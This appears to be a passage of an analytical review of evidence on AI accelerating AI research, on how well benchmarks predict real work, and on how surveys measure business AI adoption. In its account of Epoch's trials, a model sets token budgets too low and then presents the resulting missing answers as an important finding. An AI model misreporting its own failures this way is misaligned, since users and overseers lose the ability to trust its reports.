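The second step assumes that the computation available for researchers' experiments kept growing at its earlier rate. METR found no faster growth in training computation, but Anthropic could have moved chips from other work to capabilities research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computation between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped the check midway. If capabilities researchers got a larger share, the second step overstates labour's contribution.

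To support the tenfold figure, Cotra cites reports from Anthropic employees that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. These reports came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR considers them very loose evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for using a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample, its framing, and earlier research in which people answered similar questions unreliably. Employees can also become much faster at their own tasks without the company producing better models any faster.

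To make researchers ten times as productive, AI would have to speed up almost every part of their work. Cotra describes such an increase as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. If AI didn't speed up 5% of the work at all, the other 95% would have to go 19 times as fast. If it didn't speed up 10%, everything else would have to be instant. In a discussion of Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic, one commenter similarly pointed out that if half of a programmer's work is something other than coding, and all of it is necessary, faster coding can at most double the output.

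### Whether the speed-up will feed on itself

Cotra describes a feedback loop in which better models could speed up research, which would produce better models sooner. A simple extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, but expects AI to speed up researchers more and more as it improves.

Davidson divides this feedback loop into three stages. Better models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The first stage now looks much stronger than he had thought. He is less sure about the second, because researchers still have to run experiments. A doubling of progress without faster growth in computation counts against the view that a shortage of computation cancels out any gain in labour, but the shortage could still limit progress later. Some algorithms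 may also work only at larger scales, so researchers cannot discover them until they have more chips.

Davidson therefore expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he is only moderately more confident that progress will keep accelerating once that happens. Even without a self-reinforcing loop, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is some evidence against an early limit, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The finding also covers only one year, and the longer-term constraints on chips, money and power would mostly take effect later.

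The speed-up may also not compound. Reasoning models raised the pace of progress in 2024, when AI contributed much less to research, and the pace then stayed roughly constant for more than a year. Anthropic's recent gains could follow the same pattern and settle at a higher but steady rate. If the feedback loop between AI and AI research is strong, Anthropic's pace should keep rising in 2027 even though new computing capacity is growing no faster than before.

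## Whether test results carry over to real work

The ECI, the time horizon and METR's twofold estimate for Anthropic all rest mainly on tests with clearly specified tasks. Employers need to know how much finished work a model can deliver, and tests tend to overstate this.

A test's designer has to write down everything the task requires, so models get unusually complete instructions. In a job, part of the difficulty is working out what a vague request means. Automatic scoring also limits the test to faults a computer can detect, so a program can pass every check and still be too convoluted to maintain.

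A failed test run wastes only computation, but at work somebody has to find and fix the error. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, a model succeeds with probability p, and checking its output takes c hours. If the person redoes failed work from scratch, the expected time with AI is c + (1 − p)T, so delegating saves time only if c is less than pT. For a two-hour task at a 50% success rate, delegating saves half an hour on average if the check takes half an hour, and nothing if it takes an hour. Errors that the check misses cause further losses.

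Developers often describe their models without checking whether test results carry over to real work. OpenAI reports efficiency gains in "real knowledge-work tasks" for GPT-6 Astra based on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. In simulations, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. A user who has to find out which quarter of Astra's tasks went wrong could easily spend the 35 minutes saved per task on checking.

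### Epoch's trials on its own work

Epoch AI tried to measure the gap between test results and real work by giving models its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in October, when six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

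Epoch graded the results by hand, with the rubric it would use for an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

A 65% score does not mean models could do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of these results if a person had submitted them. The models may also have earned their points on the easier parts of the rubric. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

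A model can score fairly high on a test and still produce almost no usable work, because usable work may have to meet every requirement at once. If a task has ten requirements, and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently of the others, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 82% per requirement, it meets all ten 14% of the time, and at about 93%, it does so about half the time. Real requirements are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that usable output could rise suddenly after a long period in which scores improve and little changes at work.

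Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in the November round and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie at the top of the ECI. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

Most of the failures were errors of judgment. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and had many examples to follow, but it put too much information into its chart, where Epoch's designer had made a simple one. In November, models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main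 findings.

Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. If firms try to save on checking by having one model review another's work, the reviewer may approve the same faults.

In some ways, Epoch's results probably understate how useful the models are. The models had a single attempt, whereas a new employee whose chart was too cluttered would get comments and try again. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing tasks that models can already do makes it more likely that no model passes any of the remaining ones. The 11 tasks also all come from one research organisation, so the results are weak evidence about other work, such as accounting or customer service.

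Epoch found a larger shortfall when it tested original research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which agents had to discover a new training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that paper's performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This result is early and based on a comparison with only one paper.

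### Tests built from paid work

Other organisations have built tests from paid work, and the best scores on them range from a few per cent to about 75 per cent.

| Test | Work | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2026) |
| Real-SWE | Changes to companies' private code | 38.8% (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) |
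| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects in 23 fields | 2.5% (when GPT-5 scored 1.7%) |

The Remote Labor Index figures come from a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues. They date from the GPT-5 generation of models, so they don't describe the state of late 2026. The best agent succeeded on about six of the 240 projects, and GPT-5 on about four. Of the failures, 45.6% fell below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. A client would reject a project for either reason, even if much of it was right.

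Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page describes the tasks in APEX-Agents as spanning several office applications, with real tools in Google's suite. Mercor wrote the tasks with its own experts and sells its services to companies, so it benefits if the test becomes a standard. The test's margins of error are about five points either way, too wide to separate the leading models. For instance, Sonnet 5.5 leads Opus 5.5 by two points.

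Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses private code licensed from other businesses, so models could not have seen the solutions on the public internet. The tasks include billing, tax calculations and moving customers between systems, and often involve several services. Eight combinations of model and software each attempted ten tasks eight times, for a total of 640 runs. Fable 5.1's score of 38.8% therefore represents 31 successes in 80 runs. Repeating runs shows how consistent a model is on those ten tasks, but a different ten could give a very different score.

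In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, experts compare a model's finished document with one that a professional produced from the same brief, and judge which is better. A model can win with work that still needs correcting if the professional's version was worse. Suppose a report meets eight of ten requirements. It scores 80% on a rubric like Epoch's, fails if a client would accept only a complete report, and wins under GDPval's method if the professional's report met only seven. Such scoring rules can account for much of the difference between test results, even when the model and the work are the same.

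Whether test results carry over to real work also depends on which occupations a test covers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval and similar tests for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, an official US classification of occupations. They argue that many tasks do not justify the price of the best models. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and finance, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This is a reasonable way to compare expensive models, but GDPval's approach is better for forecasting the whole labour market, because most people work in fields that GDPx excludes or neglects.

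Even tests designed to resemble real work can rank models differently. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, but Kan and colleagues rate it poorly at software engineering, and it scored 17 points below Fable 5.2 in Epoch's trial.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Companies that build the models can observe them in actual use. Naam compared data from this use with test results and estimated that, at 80% success, test-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

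Naam's article also gives a test-based horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. If the ratios of 33 and 41 use the same internal figures, they imply test-based horizons of six to seven hours. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which models Naam compares and how Naam converts ECI scores to hours.

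Google's figure comes from the model card, or technical description, of Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI has published two reports. The first, *Research acceleration* (2026), came out in September and explains how the company measured success. An AI classifier reads records of researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long each task would take a person, and decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Naam relied on the second report, published under the same main title on 18 November.

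The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives success rates from that second report for tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. The first two rows of the table show these rates. The other two rows come from fitting METR's curve through them, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
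|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16-minute horizon is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios, so the very short internal horizon is not due to an arithmetic error by Naam. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but the 80% horizon barely moved because success rose more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. Both 80% figures are rough because they are far below the task lengths used for the fit.

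Naam finds that the gap with the forecasts is widening, which seems right at 80% success. But the same data would support a milder conclusion at 50%, where METR's estimate of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is around 18 times OpenAI's implied 2.2 hours.

Naam's article responds to three objections, one of which is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. METR's direct measurement of Astra suggests that this matters less than it might seem. At the usual ratio between METR's 50% and 80% horizons, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours, slightly above the figure implied by Naam's ratio of 33.

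Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison, but it has not published equivalent data. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. But "led" means completing most of a task under human supervision, a looser standard than OpenAI's.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Test designers try to remove tasks that nobody can complete, but researchers often request things that turn out not to work. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as shallow as GPT-5's, that requirement alone makes the 80% horizon more than five times shorter. If 20% of requests are impossible, no model can exceed 80%. A fair comparison would require knowing how often OpenAI's researchers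 complete the same requests.

The two estimates of human time may also assume different workers. METR times skilled outsiders, and Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who knows the project, adjusting for this difference could reduce a ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7. An employer replacing experienced staff would still face the full gap, because it pays for the hours those staff work.

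The results also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. OpenAI said in its September report that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which would make improvement look slower. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to keep for themselves, which would make it look faster. The growth in success rates therefore reflects both better models and changes in how people use them.

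Counting only the tasks that agents complete alone leaves out some of their value. In the September data, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent may still save most of a day, but that task would not count.

These objections make it unlikely that tests overstate ability by a uniform factor of 33 or 41, but they do not reconcile the two kinds of evidence. Success also varies greatly between tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A firm that mostly needs monitoring would get far more from the same agents than one that mostly needs difficult engineering.

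### METR's trials with software developers

A randomised trial avoids the problem of deciding what counts as success, because it measures how long people take with and without AI. METR ran its first such trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

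METR began a second trial in August 2025. It included more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, who had a median of ten years' experience (METR, 2026).

| Group | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

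Both intervals for the second trial include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. The estimated 18% reduction in time would mean working about 1.2 times as fast, and the most favourable end of that interval, a 38% reduction, would mean about 1.6 times as fast.

Even these figures are hard to use because of selection effects. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

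Leaving such tasks out of a trial can make the measured saving much smaller. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 10 hours without AI and 9.5 with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 80, a saving of a third. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured saving is 5%.

Measurement also became harder. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks the results are probably a lower bound on the speedup for these developers, and that AI sped them up more in early 2026 than a year before. But it considers its data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

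The first trial is therefore outdated as a guide to current tools, and people who cite its 19% slowdown as a finding about AI in general misuse it. The second trial does not support a large speed-up, but its design would probably have missed one. Neither trial covers the models of late 2026.

### Why self-reported speed-ups are unreliable

Surveys are cheaper than trials and produce much larger estimates of the speed-up from AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. A true threefold speed-up would cut the time per task by 67%, a reduction far outside both intervals in the second trial.

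METR has good reason to doubt people's estimates of how much faster or more productively they work with AI. In its first trial, developers overestimated AI's time savings by about 40 percentage points on average. They believed AI had helped when it had slowed them down. People have to guess because they can't observe how long the same task would have taken without AI.

Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up work can exaggerate the benefit, because AI changes which tasks people do. In a 40-hour week, a researcher using AI might spend 30 hours on analysis that used to take 40, and 10 hours on interactive dashboards that would have taken 80 by hand. That is 120 hours of work in 40, or three times the speed. But without AI, the researcher would never have built the dashboards. If they are worth only as much as 16 hours of analysis, the week's work is worth 1.4 times as much as it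 was without AI.

For this reason, METR also asked how much more value people produced with AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording, and METR was surprised that two questions meant to be equivalent got noticeably different answers. On one question, respondents estimated that they produced 1.3 times as much value in March 2025 and 2 times as much in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times as much a year later. March 2025 falls within the period in which METR's trial measured a slowdown, though the respondents were mostly different people doing different work.

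METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could check public output for two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The sample was also not representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who like AI may have been more likely to do so.

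Questions about what people would give up for AI have similar weaknesses. METR's median respondent would sacrifice 29% of a month's salary to keep access for that month. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, reported by The Rundown AI, the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Both answers suggest that people find the tools very useful, but nobody had to give up the salary or the colleagues. METR proposes withdrawing some respondents' access for a month to make the choice real, and asking employers as well as workers what they would pay to avoid this.

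## What share of firms use AI, and why the answers differ

AI can change employment at a firm only if somebody there uses it. Recent estimates of the share of firms that use AI range from 20% to 89%.

The low figures come from government statistics. In the Census Bureau's BTOS, 25.0% of US businesses reported using AI in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found 20% in 2025 (The Brussels Times, *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*). The highest figures come from the consulting firm McKinsey. Its 2025 survey is the source of the 88% in Stanford HAI's AI Index, and *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports 89% for this year.

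Figures from Ramp's payment records and from surveys of workers and executives fall in between. Allen describes two of these surveys. The Real-Time Population Survey asks people about their own work, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty asks executives about their firms.

| Source | Estimate | Population | What counts as use | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau (BTOS) | 25.0%, October 2026 | US businesses with employees | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | Every firm counts equally |
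| Eurostat | 20%, 2025 | EU firms with at least 10 staff | Use of any AI technology on a list | Every firm counts equally |
| Ramp | 55.9%, September 2026 | US firms that use Ramp | A payment for AI in that month | Every customer counts equally |
| McKinsey | 89%, May–June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | By each country's share of world GDP |
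| Real-Time Population Survey | 41%, November 2025 | US workers | Own use of generative AI for work | Every worker counts equally |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 78%, November 2025 | US executives | Use of AI by the firm | By employment |

### Three versions of the Census question

The BTOS sample contains about 1.2 million businesses, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). The Bureau splits them into six panels and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business is asked to respond every 12 weeks for a year. According to Allen, each survey in late 2025 received about 20,000 responses, or roughly one in ten of the businesses surveyed. This is enough to keep random error in the national rate small, but the rate could still be biased if firms that use AI are more or less likely to reply than others.

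From September 2023, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau had chosen the narrow wording to capture substantial uses and leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails.

Many respondents misunderstood the Census Bureau's question about AI use. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's account of its interviews with businesses. Some thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see themselves as producers of goods or services. Others first answered no but turned out to be using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

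The first survey after the U.S. Census Bureau broadened its question to any business function, in November 2025, gave an adoption rate of 17.3%. Nearly all of the jump came from the new wording. The Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* confirms that data collection stopped during the federal government shutdown from 1 October to 13 November, but adoption had been growing by about 4 percentage points a year, so a gap of several weeks would account for only about half a point.

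Allen's figures imply that measured use more than doubled in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%, but rose by less than half in professional services, from about 23% to 33%. This makes sense if manufacturers use AI mainly in the office rather than on the factory floor. Law firms and consultancies sell office work, so more of their AI use already counted under the old question.

The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after a presidential order renamed AI "Super Intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the resulting text, which explains that the term used to be "Artificial Intelligence or AI". The Bureau also replaced the old examples, which were mostly techniques such as machine learning and voice recognition, with uses such as forecasting, customer service and coding.

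So far, this change seems to have had little effect on the share answering yes, which was 24.6% in the last survey with the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. But more firms now seem unsure. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% answered "do not know", up from the 10% to 11% that Allen found in late 2025. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase.

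The Bureau includes the unsure firms in the total when it calculates the adoption rate. If they use AI as often as the firms that gave a definite answer, the true rate is about 29% instead of 25%.

### How much the old question missed

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) uses European data to estimate how many firms the old question missed. Eurostat asks firms whether they use any of eight technologies, such as speech recognition or machine learning, and what they use them for. About 21% of EU firms that use AI use it in production, fewer than use it for marketing and sales (35%), organising business processes (31%) or accounting (23%). On average across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it in production.

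In early 2025, about 7% of US firms reported using AI to produce goods or services. The EU average was about 4%, and only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the United States. If production use were related to other uses in the United States as it is in Europe, about 34% of US firms would have been using AI for some purpose, roughly the same as in the Netherlands.

The rate measured with the new question was only half the predicted rate. The St. Louis Fed notes that starting the projection from the 10% measured in October 2025 raises the predicted rate to 45.4%, which widens the gap.

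The St. Louis Fed thinks the form of the question is a more likely cause of the difference than firm size. A respondent who sees a list of eight technologies may remember uses that a single general question would not bring to mind. Firm size does not explain the difference, because excluding firms with fewer than 10 employees from the BTOS, as Eurostat does, hardly changes its results.

The AI supplement that the Bureau added to the BTOS from November 2025 offers some support, because its more detailed questions close part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. Some firms had only one kind of use, so the share with either must be above 23%.

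The 34% projection may also be too high. It depends on US firms having taken "producing goods or services" to mean the same as "production processes" on Eurostat's list of purposes. A US shop that used AI only for advertising might have answered yes, because the Bureau gave it no other place to report this. If many firms did so, the 7% already included some marketing and office uses, and multiplying it by five counts them twice.

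The St. Louis Fed concludes that the old question created most of the large difference between firm surveys and worker surveys. That seems too strong, because adoption measured with the new question is still only half of what was predicted.

The EU's 20% is also hard to compare with the US rate because the two surveys cover different industries. EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* lists the sectors in Eurostat's 2024 survey, and they include neither finance nor health care. In the United States, firms in both sectors use AI more than average, so leaving them out would lower the US rate. Rates also vary widely within the EU, from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark.

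### Counting firms or counting workers

The Census Bureau's headline rate counts every firm equally, whereas an employment-weighted rate gives each firm a weight equal to its number of employees:

- firm-weighted rate = firms that use AI / all firms
- employment-weighted rate = employees of firms that use AI / all employees

The table shows why weighting by employment raised the 2026 supplement's rate from 18% to 32%. It combines Allen's figures for the size of US firms with the rates of AI use that Willison calculated from the six surveys up to early October 2026.

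| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting the rates of AI use by share of firms gives an average of about 23%, while weighting them by share of employment gives about 34%. Firms with at least 250 employees contribute only 0.4 percentage points to the first average but 23 points to the second.

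The true employment-weighted rate is probably above 34%, because this calculation treats all firms with 250 or more employees alike. In the supplement, adoption reached 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

The employment-weighted rate is usually more useful for questions about jobs, but it does not measure how many workers use AI. If one department of a company with 10,000 employees uses AI, the rate counts all 10,000.

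### What workers and executives report

In US surveys, the share of workers who use AI for their jobs is higher than the share who work at firms that use it, although it should be lower. In November 2025, 41% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey said they used generative AI for their jobs, while the supplement found that 32% worked at firms that used AI. Occasional use does not explain the gap, because 35% of workers had used generative AI in the past week.

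Part of the difference could come from who is in each survey, since the BTOS leaves out farms, public employers and people who work alone. The rest suggests that employers do not know about, or do not count, some of their staff's AI use. When the Bureau asked specifically about workers' tasks, the employment-weighted share rose to 41%. But that share includes everyone employed at firms where *some* workers use AI, so it would match the worker survey only if nearly everyone at those firms used it. The Bureau's respondents therefore probably still miss some use, unless workers overstate it.

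Executives report much more AI use than firms do in the BTOS. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the employment-weighted adoption rate was 78% for AI of any kind and 54% for language models. Allen thinks the biggest reasons for the difference are probably weighting and the larger share of big firms in the executive survey.

The supplement, which came out a month after Allen's note, suggests that weighting matters less than that. Weighting raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, which explains 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys. The other 46 points must have other causes, and Allen suggests several. BTOS respondents may still think only substantial uses count, and some may not know what the rest of the firm does. Executives may also feel pressure to say their firms use AI.

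Executives may also count very light use as adoption. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Allen therefore treats the 78% as an upper bound on the share of people with access to AI tools at work.

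### The survey behind the 88%

McKinsey's figure is even higher. It is the share of respondents who say their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function, which is different from the share of organisations that do. Benaich notes that 36% of the respondents in 2026 worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Few firms are that large, so the survey provides little information about small businesses.

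Most respondents also seem to be senior. Among the 1,490 who use AI in their own work, 72% were executives or senior managers. As in the US executive survey, they may know more than a typical BTOS respondent about what happens across the organisation, but may also be keener to report AI use.

Company size alone cannot explain McKinsey's 88%, since even among very large US firms in the sectors that use AI most, the rate was only 50% to 60% in the Census supplement. McKinsey also surveys companies outside the US, but including Europe would not by itself bring the rate near 90%, since Eurostat's figure is only 20%. Stanford HAI describes the McKinsey results as self-reported and "directional rather than comprehensive". The 88% is therefore best read as a sign that AI use is nearly universal among the kinds of managers and large companies that answer McKinsey's survey.

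### How Ramp counts adopters

Ramp identifies payments for AI with software that reads the receipts and invoices from its corporate cards and bill-payment service. The software checks the seller's name and each line of the bill for AI products. Ramp's index now covers more than 85,000 US businesses.

This method does not depend on respondents understanding a question or knowing the answer. But a payment shows only that a firm bought something. Benaich points out that a company could pay for a subscription its staff rarely use.

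Ramp's index also misses some AI use. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that it leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software. Ramp adds that some employees use personal accounts for work, and that the index probably undercounts firms whose Google Workspace plans include Gemini. So the 55.9% figure probably understates the share of Ramp's own customers that use AI.

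Ramp's index probably overstates AI adoption among US firms in general. Ramp (2025) acknowledged that its customers might be more likely to adopt AI because they had already chosen an AI-oriented service for managing their spending. It called this "a fair criticism", but replied that the index might still be an underestimate because it misses free tools and personal accounts. Ramp did not estimate the size of either effect, so it is unclear from its reply which is larger.

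Comparing sectors helps. The Census figures below come from the U.S. Census Bureau, Allen and Kent Applied.

| Sector | Ramp, September 2026 | Census Bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 79.9% | 39.7% (spring 2026) |
| Finance and insurance | 73.7% | 33.9% (spring 2026) |
| Manufacturing | 60.9% | about 12% (late 2025) |
| Retail | 49.9% | about 14% (spring 2026) |
| Health care | 42.5% | 24.8% (September 2026) |
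| All sectors | 55.9% | 23.8% (September 2026) |

Some of the Census figures are several months older, and EIG, a research organisation, puts the standard error of the Bureau's sector estimates at about 1 to 3 points. Neither the age gap nor sampling error could explain differences this large. Ramp's rate is higher in every sector, so having many technology companies as customers does not fully explain its high total.

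Sectors also rank differently in the two sources. Manufacturers use AI more than average among Ramp's customers but less than average in the BTOS, so Ramp's manufacturers are probably unusual. Health care's rate is well below average among Ramp's customers but slightly above average in the BTOS. This may be because clinics get AI as part of their medical software, which Ramp would not count as an AI purchase.

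### Ramp's dispute with the Census Bureau

Ramp argued for almost a year that the Census Bureau was greatly underestimating adoption. Ramp said the phrase "goods and services" in the Bureau's survey question was confusing, and that the question left out departments such as finance, sales and customer service, where firms use AI heavily. The Bureau's interviews confirmed both points, and the new wording addressed them.

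Ramp was right about the wording of the Census question, but its own estimate could still be wrong. The new wording raised the Census figure from about 10% to 18%, which closed only about a fifth of the gap with Ramp's December 2025 rate of 46.6%. By September 2026, the gap had widened again, to 32 points. Much of the remaining gap probably reflects the difference between Ramp's customers and ordinary firms.

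Ramp also exaggerated when it wrote that the official rate "refused to budge" under the old question. The rate was low, but it grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Ramp's own index grew by 28% in the following year, though from a much higher starting point.

A Census economist who worked on the survey told Ramp that they had opposed changing the question because the Bureau would lose the ability to follow adoption from 2023 onwards. The Bureau could have avoided this by asking some firms the old question and others the new one for a few months to see how the answers compared.

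### Growth within each series

Estimates of how quickly AI use is spreading differ much less than estimates of how many firms use it. The table compares growth over periods when each source's question or definition stayed broadly the same. For the new BTOS series, it uses averages of six surveys, because six surveys cover all the panels once.

| Series | Period | Change | Growth in the share | Yearly growth in the odds |
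|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, old question | Year to September 2025 | about 5.7% to 9.6% | 68% | 1.8 times |
| BTOS, second question | 36 weeks to summer 2026 | 17.9% to 23.3% | 30% | 1.6 times |
| Eurostat | 2024 to 2025 | 13.5% to 20% | 48% | 1.6 times |
| Ramp | Year to September 2026 | 43.8% to 55.9% | 28% | 1.6 times |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Year to November 2025 | 31.0% to 40.7% | 31% | 1.5 times |
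| McKinsey | 2025 to 2026 | 88% to 89% | 1% | 1.1 times |

Growth in the share of firms using AI ranges from 1% to 68%, mainly because the series start at such different levels. The odds of use (users divided by non-users) adjust for those starting levels, and they were multiplied by about 1.5 to 1.8 each year in every series except McKinsey's. McKinsey's share rose by one point, which is within the margin of error for a survey of 1,719 respondents, so it is almost no evidence of how fast adoption is growing.

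Despite this agreement, adoption may not keep growing at this rate. The estimates cover different populations and periods, and the pace of growth in Eurostat's series has varied a lot. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* reports that the EU rate rose only from 7.7% in 2021 to 8.1% in 2023, before it began to rise quickly.

In the United States, AI adoption has recently sped up according to the BTOS but slowed according to Ramp. Successive 12-week averages of the BTOS are 17.9%, 18.9%, 20.8% and 23.3%, so each rise was larger than the last. Ramp's rate rose by about 1.3 percentage points a month from December to March and 0.9 points a month from March to September.

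Neither change is conclusive, because both samples changed over the period. The Bureau draws a new sample every year, and the last of the four averages comes from firms that joined in late July 2026. But the rate rose by only 0.3 points between the final survey of the old sample and the first of the new one, so the new sample is unlikely to explain most of the increase. Ramp's sample grew from just over 30,000 businesses in early 2025 to more than 85,000. If the newer customers are more typical of firms in general, Ramp's index would grow more slowly than adoption among the firms already in it.

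Short-term changes in AI use are especially unreliable for small groups of firms. In September 2025, the investment company Apollo published a chart of BTOS data in which large firms' rate of AI use appeared to fall from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Under the new question, Willison found that large firms' rate rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40% in October.

### Why joining the series misleads

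AI adoption in the BTOS grew by a factor of about 3.9 between September 2023 and November 2026, excluding the jump from about 10% to 17.3% when the Bureau changed the question. It grew about 2.7-fold before the jump and 1.4-fold after it. A chart that joined all the figures would include the jump and show an almost sevenfold increase, from 3.7% to 25.0%.

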